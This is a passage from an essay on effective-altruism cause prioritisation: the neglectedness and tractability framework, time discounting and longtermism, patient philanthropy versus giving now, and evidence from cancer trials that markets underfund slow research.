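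The tenfold advantage applies only to projects that society almost funded. A project that society never seriously considered may be arbitrarily bad. A new donor should also compare themselves with the least enthusiastic people who still fund the cause, because those people decide where funding stops. If they care about animals as much as the new donor does, the new donor has no advantage over them.

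Patents can create a similar gap for long-horizon technology. If firms reject a slow-to-develop drug because its patent would expire too soon, that gives a donor less reason to doubt the drug than bad laboratory results would.

It can be hard to separate the reasons a cause is neglected, as Coefficient Giving's comparison of cancer and tuberculosis shows. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people but receives about 100 times as much research funding, $80 billion a year against $800 million, so tuberculosis gets about a twelfth as much per death. One possible reason is that tuberculosis mostly affects poor people, who can't pay much for new drugs, but that doesn't make research less valuable. Another is that doctors can already cure most cases with cheap antibiotics, which leaves less for research to add. A donor should discount the gap by the share that the existing cure explains.

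### Technologies that pay off all at once

Arepo also objects that some problems yield little until someone solves them completely. Examples include vaccines, cold fusion, space elevators and mass-produced lab-grown meat. If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, the easy early steps are worth no more than the hard late ones, because the result needs all of them. Diminishing returns would then be irrelevant to much long-horizon technology.

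When donors don't know how much work a problem needs, the expected return per dollar diminishes even if the benefit comes all at once. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) assumes that a problem remains unsolved until total spending reaches some unknown threshold, D. Suppose that a field has spent $10 million so far and that D lies somewhere between there and $10 billion. That range contains about ten doublings. If each is equally likely to contain D, the next $10 million has about a 10 percent chance of producing the breakthrough. The last doubling has the same chance, judged from today, but costs about 500 times as much.

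This reply doesn't work when people know roughly what D is. If an experiment needs a $500 million machine, the first $10 million achieves nothing unless someone else provides the rest. Similarly, raising spending on Covid vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have changed the chance of getting them to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have changed that chance a great deal.

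Cotton-Barratt turned the idea into a formula for the value of the next dollar, kB/z. B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total spent so far, and k measures the chance of progress. These correspond to importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce that framework and took the match as some evidence that it is sound.

In the simplest version, k is p / ln(y/z), where z is the field's total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time that total reaches y. If a donor expects a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level, k is 0.5/4.6, or about 0.11. If the same chance requires 1 million times the current level, k is 0.5/13.8, or about 0.04. Multiplying the required spending by 10,000 therefore cuts tractability by only two-thirds, which would explain why Kwa finds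 that tractability varies so little.

The calculation assumes that early success is possible. Cotton-Barratt excludes perpetual motion machines, for which p is close to zero, and travel to other stars, which nobody could achieve soon however much money was spent. Critics of speculative technology often doubt that early success is possible, and the formula gives them no reason to change their minds.

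Cotton-Barratt tried a related formula on nuclear fusion, using illustrative figures. Yearly spending was $5 billion, the yearly benefit of fusion was $1 trillion, and there was a 50 percent chance of success by the time spending had reached 100 times its current level. Roughly speaking, an extra $5 billion would bring fusion forward by a year if research succeeded. Allowing for the odds gives:

($1,000 billion ÷ $5 billion) × (0.5 ÷ 4.6) ≈ $22 of benefit per dollar

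So a well-funded field can still be good value for donors. Fusion would score only about 2.6 for neglectedness, but its importance would make up for that. This conclusion rests on the generous assumptions that other funders would not cut their spending in response to the gift, and that a year's head start is worth as much in today's terms whether fusion arrives soon or a century from now.

### Causes that are too neglected

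Set-up costs can make the first dollars spent on a neglected cause less useful than later ones. Someone who starts work on an untouched cause has to learn about it without any earlier work to build on. *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) describes how Saulius Šimčikas ran into this problem while studying farmed baitfish, fish stocking and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. Šimčikas had at first considered it purely an advantage that seemingly nobody was working on these topics.

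Economists expect returns to diminish in a competitive industry partly because firms don't stay small while returns are rising. A firm whose unit costs fall as it grows will undercut its rivals and expand until those costs stop falling. A charity or research field in the same position can grow only if it persuades donors that each extra dollar would do more than the last, so it may stay too small for years.

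80,000 Hours thinks that rising returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. It says they might occur in very small fields, but is unsure, because early work on a new problem also shows whether more work is worthwhile. Coefficient Giving says that, in its experience, the first dollars in a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect.

That experience may not help a small donor. A funder that can spend $42 million in a year can pay the set-up costs itself and then collect the benefits, but someone with $5,000 has to hope that others will give too. Whether a cause is too neglected therefore depends partly on how much the donor can give and whom they can persuade.

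Donny Feng argues that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. More investment makes panels cheaper and encourages people to build storage and grid connections, which makes additional panels more useful. Feng concludes that a donor who avoids solar because it is crowded may miss the steepest part of the curve.

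The example is less clear than it looks, because Cotton-Barratt counts experience curves as evidence for *logarithmic* returns. On such a curve, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, so each extra dollar lowers the cost by a smaller percentage than the last. But the smaller saving applies to a larger market, so the two effects could roughly cancel. Even if solar as a whole has rising returns, private investors and governments already invest heavily in it, so a donor would still have to find something useful that they won't fund.

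*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work raises or lowers the value of additional work. This version can handle rising returns, but a donor has to estimate the shape of the returns curve, which is much harder than looking up a budget.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) defends the original formula against the charge that it assumes diminishing returns. The formula is an application of the chain rule from calculus, which breaks one rate of change into several and multiplies them. It therefore holds for a curve of any shape, including one where returns diminish only after someone has paid the set-up costs. The post also warns that a donor who considers only what the next dollar achieves will never pay to set up a field, even when the later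 gains would easily cover the cost.

The algebra is right, but a cause's budget alone still doesn't show the marginal value of funding it. The formula gives the right answer if someone correctly estimates that the next 1 percent of funding will achieve nothing, but not if they assume that all causes have similar tractability. The same post notes that the factors aren't independent. For example, if importance and tractability are equally likely to be both 2 or both 0, each averages 1 and the product of the averages is 1, but the average of their product is 2.

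### Empty budgets and double counting

The formula has a problem when nobody has spent anything. The first dollar is then an infinite percentage increase, which Arepo says makes the tractability of an untouched problem either zero or undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids dividing by zero by assuming that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody. The formula can still be useful for comparing less extreme cases, such as malaria and diabetes.

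A more serious problem is that people can make a cause look neglected by defining it narrowly. Helping one poor family that has never received aid is a cause with no funding, but it costs the same as helping their neighbours. 80,000 Hours concedes that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and advises users to define the problem the same way for every factor. *Everything is neglected* recommends comparing a cause with a donor's realistic alternatives and specifying which part of the cause they would fund. A narrow comparison can be useful when the parts differ. For example, work on nuclear war attracts a fair amount of funding, but very little of it pays for ways to grow food after a war.

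Counting the money is particularly difficult for technology. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct spending, meaning money from people deliberately working on the problem. By that measure, research on the causes of ageing is highly neglected. Yet 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from other biomedical research. It allows for this by lowering the tractability score, since other scientists will already have tried many promising approaches. A donor who counts only direct spending but doesn't lower the tractability score will overrate the cause.

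The opposite mistake is counting the same advantage twice. A donor might give ageing research a high neglectedness score because few people work on it, and then a high tractability score because few people have taken the easy opportunities. The 80,000 Hours definition is meant to prevent this by measuring tractability against a *percentage* increase in resources, as the share of the problem that doubling them would solve. This measure replaced an earlier qualitative score for how solvable a problem seems.

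Arepo thinks the middle terms are pointless because they all cancel, as would any unrelated number that one multiplied and divided by. The usual reply is that the separate factors are easier to estimate than the final answer. People can find out what a field spends, and they may have some idea of what doubling that spending would do, even if they can't say what $1,000 would achieve.

Another variant defines tractability as the share of the problem that an extra dollar would solve. Multiplying that by importance gives the marginal value directly, so neglectedness is no longer a separate factor but one of several that determine tractability, along with others such as political opposition and scientific difficulty. A donor first ranks causes by comparing their importance with their funding, then asks whether the other obstacles are large enough to reverse the order. This method can't produce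 a single score, but it keeps the donor from treating a small budget as a merit in itself. Donors who can estimate the value of the next dollar directly, as they often can for bed nets, don't need the framework.

### Popular movements and personal fit

*Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) criticises effective altruists for ignoring popular causes. Its main example is the abolition of slavery, which campaigners won through mass mobilisation and alliances such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. In a political movement, new supporters can attract others and make the cause harder to ignore, so each may add more than the last. Voting is similar, since extra votes change the result only when they produce a majority.

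A commenter replied that nobody thinks extra effort on a popular cause is worthless. But people have limited time and money, so they would need evidence that their support would do more there than elsewhere. The example of abolition shows that a large movement can win, but not whether its last thousand supporters mattered more than its first thousand. New donors can also attract others to an obscure cause, perhaps more easily than to a well-known one. The post also tentatively suggests that neglectedness is an advantage for charitable donations and a disadvantage for political action, so it gives donors little reason not to fund research.

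Arepo's last objection is that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of any problem, so the important factor is how well a person suits a cause. A member of 80,000 Hours replied beneath *Against neglectedness* that the organization's framework already includes personal fit, which can make one cause up to 100 times better than another for a particular person. Personal fit matters less to donors, because they contribute money instead of their own skills.

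What a gift can achieve still depends on how many people work in the field. The same reply suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, an extra researcher becomes twice as valuable and an extra dollar half as valuable. A technology can therefore look neglected because few people work on it, even though more money would achieve little until more scientists have trained in the field.

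### Why is it neglected?

A careful donor has to find out why a cause receives so little support, and whether the reason makes the cause less valuable. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other donors have any reason to neglect the problem. For research, it also suggests checking whether the field is new or falls between two disciplines, because academics tend to neglect such fields.

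Several things could explain why ageing research has a small direct budget. 80,000 Hours reports that many scientists believe the problem is very hard, which weakens the case for funding it. The large amount of related medical research also weakens the case, since it may already have covered the best ideas. But short patent protection and donors' wish for quick results may also keep money away, and neither makes a successful therapy less useful.

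Asking the people who turned the work down can help a donor learn why a cause is neglected. If biologists say they would do the research with a ten-year grant, a donation could fill that gap. If they say they tried the approach and it failed, the cause may be neglected for good reason.

How long the neglect will last also matters. If people ignore a problem because they haven't noticed it, they may start funding work on it once the danger becomes obvious, and an early gift might do the most good by getting their attention. If they ignore it because they don't care about those who would benefit, as with many farmed animals, donors may have to keep funding the work themselves.

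## How the time to payoff changes the value of a gift

People may neglect a cause because it takes a long time to pay off, and a donor may then find good projects there that nobody else has funded. Apart from this, a long wait is not a reason to fund a project. If two gifts would bring the same benefit with the same chance of success, the quicker one is better because people benefit sooner. A longer wait also leaves more time for something to go wrong. A slow project can still be the better choice if its benefits are larger or last longer, but the donor needs a reason to expect this.

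### Counting the years gained

Suppose researchers will finish a new technology 31 years from now, and it will then be worth $10 billion a year to its users. A gift has a 1 percent chance of helping the researchers finish a year earlier. An extra year of use would be worth $10 billion, so the gift is worth 1 percent of that, or $100 million. The year gained is the speed-up, the time by which a gift brings forward a technology that would have arrived anyway.

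The donor should get credit only for the one year of use that the gift adds. If people used the technology for 40 years, it would be worth $400 billion in all, and 1 percent of that is $4 billion. But that figure is forty times too high, because people would have had the technology for 39 of those years without the gift.

A gift to a young field can bring a technology forward by much less time than the donor would guess. Suppose the technology needs a fixed amount of work, and researchers now spend $10 million a year on it but will be spending $1 billion a year by the time they are close to finishing. A $10 million gift doubles this year's work, but the technology arrives less than four days sooner, because that is how long the later researchers would take to do the same work. Early work is worth more than this if later researchers can't start without it, or if it persuades other funders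 to join. Donors to neglected fields are often counting on one of those two effects.

### What a later benefit is worth today

The $100 million arrives in 30 years. Donors can compare it with a benefit today by applying a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce the value of later benefits. The table also shows a gift that has the same chance of bringing forward an equally valuable technology by a year, but whose benefit arrives in 3 years.

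| Discount rate | Benefit in 3 years | Benefit in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2% | $94 million | $55 million |
| 5% | $86 million | $23 million |

To match the quick gift, the slow one would need to be 1.7 times as likely to succeed at a 2 percent discount rate, and 3.7 times as likely at 5 percent. That is possible when the long wait has kept other funders away, as can happen with drugs that take so long to develop that little patent protection is left.

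Donors have several reasons to discount later benefits, and these don't apply equally to every gift. People will probably be richer in 30 years, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If doubling someone's income halves the good that another dollar does them, and incomes grow by 2 percent a year, then a dollar of benefit loses about 2 percent of its value each year. This matters less for health, since a year without pain is presumably worth about as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

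The technology may also be obsolete before it arrives, because something better has replaced it or another group has solved the same problem in another way. If the chance of this is 3 percent a year, the technology has only a 40 percent chance of still being useful after 30 years. This lowers the gift's value at a 2 percent discount rate from $55 million to about $22 million. The deduction would count the risk twice if the original 1 percent chance already included it.

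The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Most philosophers who have written about this reject it for decisions that affect other people, because an illness hurts just as much in 2126 as in 2026. Even at a low rate of 1 percent a year, saving one life today would be worth as much as saving about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now.

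Refusing to discount the interests of future people also has awkward results, since a small gain to every future generation could then outweigh a great sacrifice now. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, Andreas Mogensen considers whether people may favour nearby generations for the same kind of reason that they favour relatives. If so, a donor could discount the interests of distant descendants without believing that those people matter less in themselves.

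### The case for longtermism

Without pure time preference, the number of people who might live in the future matters a great deal. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects more than about a century away are the most important feature of what people do today. They compare several projects' expected benefits with those of bed nets, which they estimate save one life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

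The main estimate in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is that at least 10²⁴ people will live in the future, on average across all the possibilities. This figure depends on unlikely scenarios in which people settle other star systems or create conscious computer programs, so the paper repeats the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ people. The lowest figure assumes that humans stay on Earth for about a million years, with 10 billion lives per century.

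| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, 1996–2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km wide | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Most of these "lives saved" are lives that would never begin if humanity died out. The pandemic row, for example, starts with a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic causes extinction in the next hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that chance by a hundredth. Each $100 would reduce it by about 2 in 10 quadrillion, which is an expected 200 million lives saved if the future contains 10²⁴ people.

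Of the projects in the table that donors could still fund, only AI safety beats bed nets on the lowest population estimate. It also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it, and assume a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They also say neglectedness is crucial to their argument. They aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best projects of this kind.

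The projects could all have long-lasting effects, and this has little to do with how long a donor waits for results. NASA's survey took 16 years to find over 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, but it was useful as soon as it started finding them. Its effects could last for millions of years because extinction is what Greaves and MacAskill call a persistent state, meaning the world would stay in it for a very long time. A gift that makes such a state more or less likely has a lasting effect.

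Speeding up a technology usually has no such effect. In the example above, people benefit for one extra year, and from then on they have the technology with or without the gift. A longtermist may therefore see very little long-term value in the gift, even though its benefits take thirty years to arrive.

### Safety and speed

One argument for giving speed enormous weight comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with around 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion potential lives. On this reasoning, a donor who brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

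Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being, including that of people who might never be born, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of what the future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years. Speeding up technology by one year would be worth only as much as reducing the risk by one in a billion. Hurrying even a very beneficial technology would therefore be a mistake if it made extinction slightly more likely.

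In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress came a year earlier. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the much higher quality of the final period. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through a new weapon, the end also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year and gain nothing to replace it. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely.

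A donor rarely speeds up everything at once, so it matters which technology the gift advances. The usual longtermist advice is to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines, relative to dangerous ones. The EA Forum's *speeding up development* summarises Nick Beckstead's distinction between faster development and "trajectory changes", which include reducing the risk of extinction. A single gift can do both, and the trajectory change may be worth far more. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives another example of a trajectory change. If humanity's values become fixed at some point, improving them before then could affect people for millions of years.

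Speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that such a person would want life-extending technology to arrive before today's people die, but would have to weigh that against the risk of catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom calculates this tradeoff for AI far more capable than humans. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent.

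If safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly. A 3 percent discount rate generally lengthens the delay, because it reduces the value of extra centuries of life but hardly changes how much dying soon counts. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch.

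Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, attacks this decision and says Bostrom must take responsibility for starting there. The dispute also affects research on ageing. A therapy that came ten years sooner could save many lives, but if future generations count, the ten years would hardly matter next to a small change in the risk of extinction.

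### How far ahead can donors see?

The longtermist calculations depend on predicting effects that nobody will observe for centuries. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests whether the size of the future can make up for this uncertainty. He compares spending $1 million on health in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to help civilisation survive the next thousand years. The value of the second gift is:

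p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the gift raises the chance of survival, and v(t) is the yearly value of having a civilisation t years after that first millennium. The rate r is the number of events per year that would cancel the gift's effect. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the gift saved, or a new civilisation could replace the one the gift failed to save. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by year t, so r works like a discount rate, even for someone with no pure time preference.

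Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for p. He assumed that if everyone on Earth worked on survival for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A gift of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumed that people would start settling other stars in about a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light.

The result depends mostly on r, the rate of cancelling events. If one happens every 1,000 years on average, the health gift does about 3,000 times as much good as the survival gift. If one happens every 10,000 years, the survival gift does 3.3 times as much good as the health gift, and if one happens every 100,000 years, it does 33,000 times as much. The two gifts do equal good at about one event every 7,400 years, a rate that Tarsney considers high but possible.

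Nobody knows r, and averaging over the possibilities favours the survival gift. A 1 percent chance that such events happen only once in a million years would alone make the survival gift's average value about 470,000 times the health gift's. Tarsney therefore finds the case for longtermism robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, nearly all of the survival gift's expected value comes from very unlikely scenarios. A donor who won't stake money on tiny chances of huge rewards can reasonably decline to make the survival gift.

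Tarsney's model covers only attempts to move the world into one lasting state instead of another. It leaves out gifts that merely speed things up, so it provides no support for funding the technology in the example above.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that far-future effects may dominate a few decisions but doubts that this is common. One reason is that large changes often fade. Researchers found no statistically significant differences in population or poverty between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects may have lasted much longer, such as the plough's influence on the roles of men and women, but Thorstad considers findings of this kind few and disputed.

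Thorstad also argues that good and bad effects partly cancel out when people know little about either. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. Donors to technology face the same problem. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the AI industry more careful, and Thorstad notes that they may have helped fund dangerous systems. Finally, a project with huge long-term value may exist without any donor knowing about it.

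Thorstad uses NASA's asteroid survey as an example of a decision that largely avoids these problems. Scientists can predict orbits far ahead and have evidence about past impacts, and extinction would be permanent. Thorstad estimates that the survey cost about $7 per future life saved, even on a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives. But the inputs he lists, which include a 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact this century and a one-in-a-million chance that an impact causes extinction, give about $42,000 per life. Bed nets would be better at that price. If there were a thousand times as many future people, the survey would cost about $42 per life and be much better than bed nets.

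Defenders of longtermism reply that even if most decisions have no predictable effect after a century, donors need to find only one exception, such as the asteroid survey, and give to it. Greaves and MacAskill add that if no good project exists today, a donor could pay for research to find one or save the money until one appears. To defeat their case by arguing that long-term effects are unpredictable, a critic would have to show that donors will almost certainly never find such a project. This reply is persuasive that good long-term projects exist, but it gives no reason to assume that a particular long-term technology is one of them.

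Critics can also object on moral grounds, for example by denying that it is good to bring more people into existence. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson, 2023) presents a series of "impossibility results" for people who reject longtermism on moral grounds, whatever donors could achieve. These results don't apply to critics who instead doubt what money can achieve.

Even if longtermists are right, it doesn't follow that donors should move most of their money to long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive version is true. Perhaps only the best few projects for the far future do more good than bed nets.

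### Giving now or investing to give later

A donor who has chosen a cause still has to decide when to fund it. The economist Philip Trammell defends patient philanthropy in his paper *Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World*. He starts from the fact that most people prefer benefits soon and care less about their descendants than about themselves. They therefore save less for later generations than someone who cared equally about everyone would want. Governments and ordinary donors who serve their wishes do the same.

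A patient donor can't make other people save, but can invest money and later give it to generations that others have left underfunded. This is much like the argument from neglectedness, with generations in place of causes, and it has the same limit. Once patient donors provide a large share of the money meant for the people they want to help, they have less reason to save more.

A donor can do more good by waiting if investments grow faster than the cost of doing good. Suppose investments return 5 percent a year, while the cost of a given benefit rises by 3 percent. After 50 years, the donor could buy about 2.6 times as much good as today. The risk that a government confiscates the money or fund managers waste it reduces the expected gain, and a 2 percent yearly chance of losing everything would eliminate it.

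In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. At 7 percent a year, $10 billion grows to $8.68 trillion in a century whether a foundation or the recipients hold it. If the recipients would rather spend it on food and medicine, spending it probably helps them more. Trammell replied in a comment on the post that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would choose to be.

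Bouchard's second argument compares the lives saved. Today, $10 billion could save at least 1,818,000 lives through GiveWell's recommended charities. If the poorest countries became as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, so the $8.68 trillion would save only 1,157,000. This result depends on the cost of saving a life growing by about 7.5 percent a year, slightly faster than the investments. If the cost grew by 6 percent a year, the patient donor would save far more lives.

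Trammell says his argument could hold even if a hundred years is too long to wait. It implies only that giving at some later date is probably better than giving today. This makes the claim harder to refute, but less useful to a donor who has to pick the date.

Bouchard also doubts that a foundation could carry out a century-old plan, since new technology may have made the plan obsolete. She cites Thorstad's observation that most Western democracies prohibit accumulating funds for that long, and she expects governments to stop any foundation that grew as large as the calculations imply.

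Saving money to give later may not be neglected. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Trammell helped to set up, started in 2021 with $1 million and a goal of $100 million. Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”*, points out that foundations and wealthy donors already have trillions of dollars invested. In an emergency, the problem would be persuading them to spend it. Much of this money isn't reserved for the long term, but that doesn't show why a small fund would fill the gap.

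Donors to research have another reason to hesitate before investing their money to give later. Scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. If a technology needs thirty years of such steps, waiting twenty years to fund the first could delay the technology by twenty years. The money could grow in an index fund in the meantime, but the larger budget might recover only part of the lost time.

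### The debate in 2026

The expected increase in donations from AI fortunes gave donors new reasons to give sooner. If the new donors fund the most cost-effective opportunities first, later donors will have to accept worse ones. Suppose returns are logarithmic and yearly spending on a cause is about to rise from $100 million to $400 million. After the increase, an extra dollar will do a quarter as much good as it does today. A donor who invests the money instead, earning 7 percent a year, would need more than 20 years to make up for that, even if spending rose no further.

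Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, said at a July 2026 event that his organisation wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. Rob Reich, who also spoke there, gave another reason to spend sooner, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Some AI leaders expect their technology to bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years. If they are right, philanthropy may have fewer problems left to solve, so donors who believe them should spend before then and also fund work on making the transition safe while it can still help.

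Reich worried that the money would instead sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose charities later, with no deadline. Berger was less concerned because he understood that the funds pay out around 20 percent of their assets a year on average, compared with 5 percent for a typical foundation. Reich replied that an average can hide accounts that pay out nothing for decades. The figures would not distinguish donors who have a good reason to wait from those who have put off the decision.

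A newer argument for holding some money back is that it could be valuable to buy AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss this in Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). If AI made research ten times cheaper over the next ten years, $1 million invested at 7 percent a year would then pay for as much research as nearly $20 million does today.

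But cheap AI labour would be available to everyone, including firms and governments, so much of the research a donor had saved up for might happen without the donation. The donor would then have to find useful work that others still wouldn't fund. Cheap labour would also reduce the value of some research gifts made now. If AI systems in 2040 could do a year of today's research in a month, funding a year of research today would bring a later breakthrough forward by only about a month.

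These arguments imply that the best time to give depends on what the gift pays for. A donor who expects AI to make research much cheaper has a reason to put off funding theoretical work that computers could do later, but little reason to put off buying bed nets for children who are at risk this year. Long clinical trials can't wait either. If researchers must follow patients for 18 years to learn whether a drug prevents a disease, cheaper analysis at the end will save little time, and a donor who wants the answer by 2045 has to pay for the trial to start in 2027.

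## Tests of whether long research is underfunded

Paying now for an 18-year trial makes sense only if nobody else would pay for it. This is hard to test, because nobody keeps a list of the projects that firms turned down for being too slow. A project may also never have started because few people would buy the product or because the science isn't ready. Cancer research offers an unusually good test, because economists can count the trials for each group of patients and predict how long they will take.

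### Cancer trials from 1973 to 2011

American regulators usually approve a cancer drug only if it helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly when most patients would otherwise die within a year, but not when most would live for another ten. Budish and colleagues therefore used patients' survival time as a stand-in for the commercialisation lag. They grouped cancers as doctors do, by the organ where the cancer started and how far it has spread, and matched American survival records with a National Cancer Institute registry that lists which patients could join each trial.

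| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer (it has come back) | Poor | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer (it has spread to distant organs) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional cancer (it has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised cancer (it has not spread) | About 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ cancer (it has not invaded nearby tissue) | Excellent | 152 |
| People without cancer (prevention trials) | | 523 |

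Budish and colleagues also found that, across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, each 10-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. After adjusting for the number of patients, the figure was about 11 percent.

On its own, this doesn't show that firms neglect slow research. Better treatments for early cancers might be harder to find, or patients might need them less.

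### Cancers with shorter trials

Researchers can separate the effect of the wait from these other explanations by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas. In these cancers, blood cell counts and bone marrow samples show whether a treatment is working long before anyone knows how long patients will live. Regulators accept such measurements as surrogate endpoints, which are early results that stand in for survival. Among approved drugs for which Budish and colleagues could find the details, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53 percent of those for other cancers.

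The shortage of trials for less deadly cancers doesn't appear among blood cancers, although it should if weak demand or difficult science were the cause. Blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. The difference was still 59 to 78 percent after allowing for how many people had the disease or how many years of life they lost to it.

The extra trials were for the less deadly blood cancers. Among the deadliest cancers, where any trial would be short, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it unlikely that blood cancers are simply easier to study. The comparison could still be misleading if the science were easier only for the less deadly blood cancers.

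Budish and colleagues roughly estimate from these differences that cutting the lag by one year would increase research investment by 7 to 23 percent. But a sensible government would also fund more trials if they became quicker, so firms' response to the wait isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Private and public trials

Budish and colleagues compared privately and publicly funded trials to test whether firms avoid slow research more than society would. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, the number of public trials fell by about 9 percent and the number of private trials by about 13 percent. The prostate cancer trials in the earlier example fit this pattern, since a biotechnology company paid for the 3-year trial and the National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted longer than a 20-year patent, and essentially all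 of them had public funding.

The public figure may not be a good measure of what society would choose. Public funders may deliberately take on the slow trials that firms avoid, or they may mostly test new uses for drugs that firms already developed. The registry also lists a sponsor for only about half of the trials.

The history of cancer prevention supports the same conclusion. By the time of the study, American regulators had approved only six products for preventing cancer, counting the cervical cancer vaccines as one. Four relied on surrogate endpoints. The makers of the cervical cancer vaccines, for example, had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with human papillomavirus, not the cancer it can cause years later. Public funders paid most of the cost of the trials of the other two, tamoxifen for breast cancer and BCG for bladder cancer. No firm had developed a cancer prevention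 drug by paying for a trial that didn't use a surrogate endpoint.

### The years of life at stake

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for patients with blood cancers, both deadly and less deadly. For other cancers, it improved mostly for patients with the deadliest kinds, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015).

Budish and colleagues estimated that if survival from other cancers had improved in the same way as survival from blood cancers, the average five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher by 2003. In their data, raising a patient's chance of surviving five years from 0 to 100% adds 8.1 years of life, so 13.2 points add about 1.07 years per patient. Across all Americans diagnosed with these cancers in 2003, that is about 890,000 lost years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year.

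This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. It also measures the cost of slow trials, not the cost of firms' bias against them. Some of the loss would remain even if firms were as patient as society, because sick people would still have to wait while researchers tested a drug.

### What this means for donors

For cancer drugs, the study strongly supports premise 1, that markets pay mainly for short-term results. It can't separate the effect of short patents from the effect of impatience, and Budish and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found remarkably little evidence that stronger patents lead to more research. Donors can pay for a trial without knowing the cause, but they need to know it before campaigning for longer patents.

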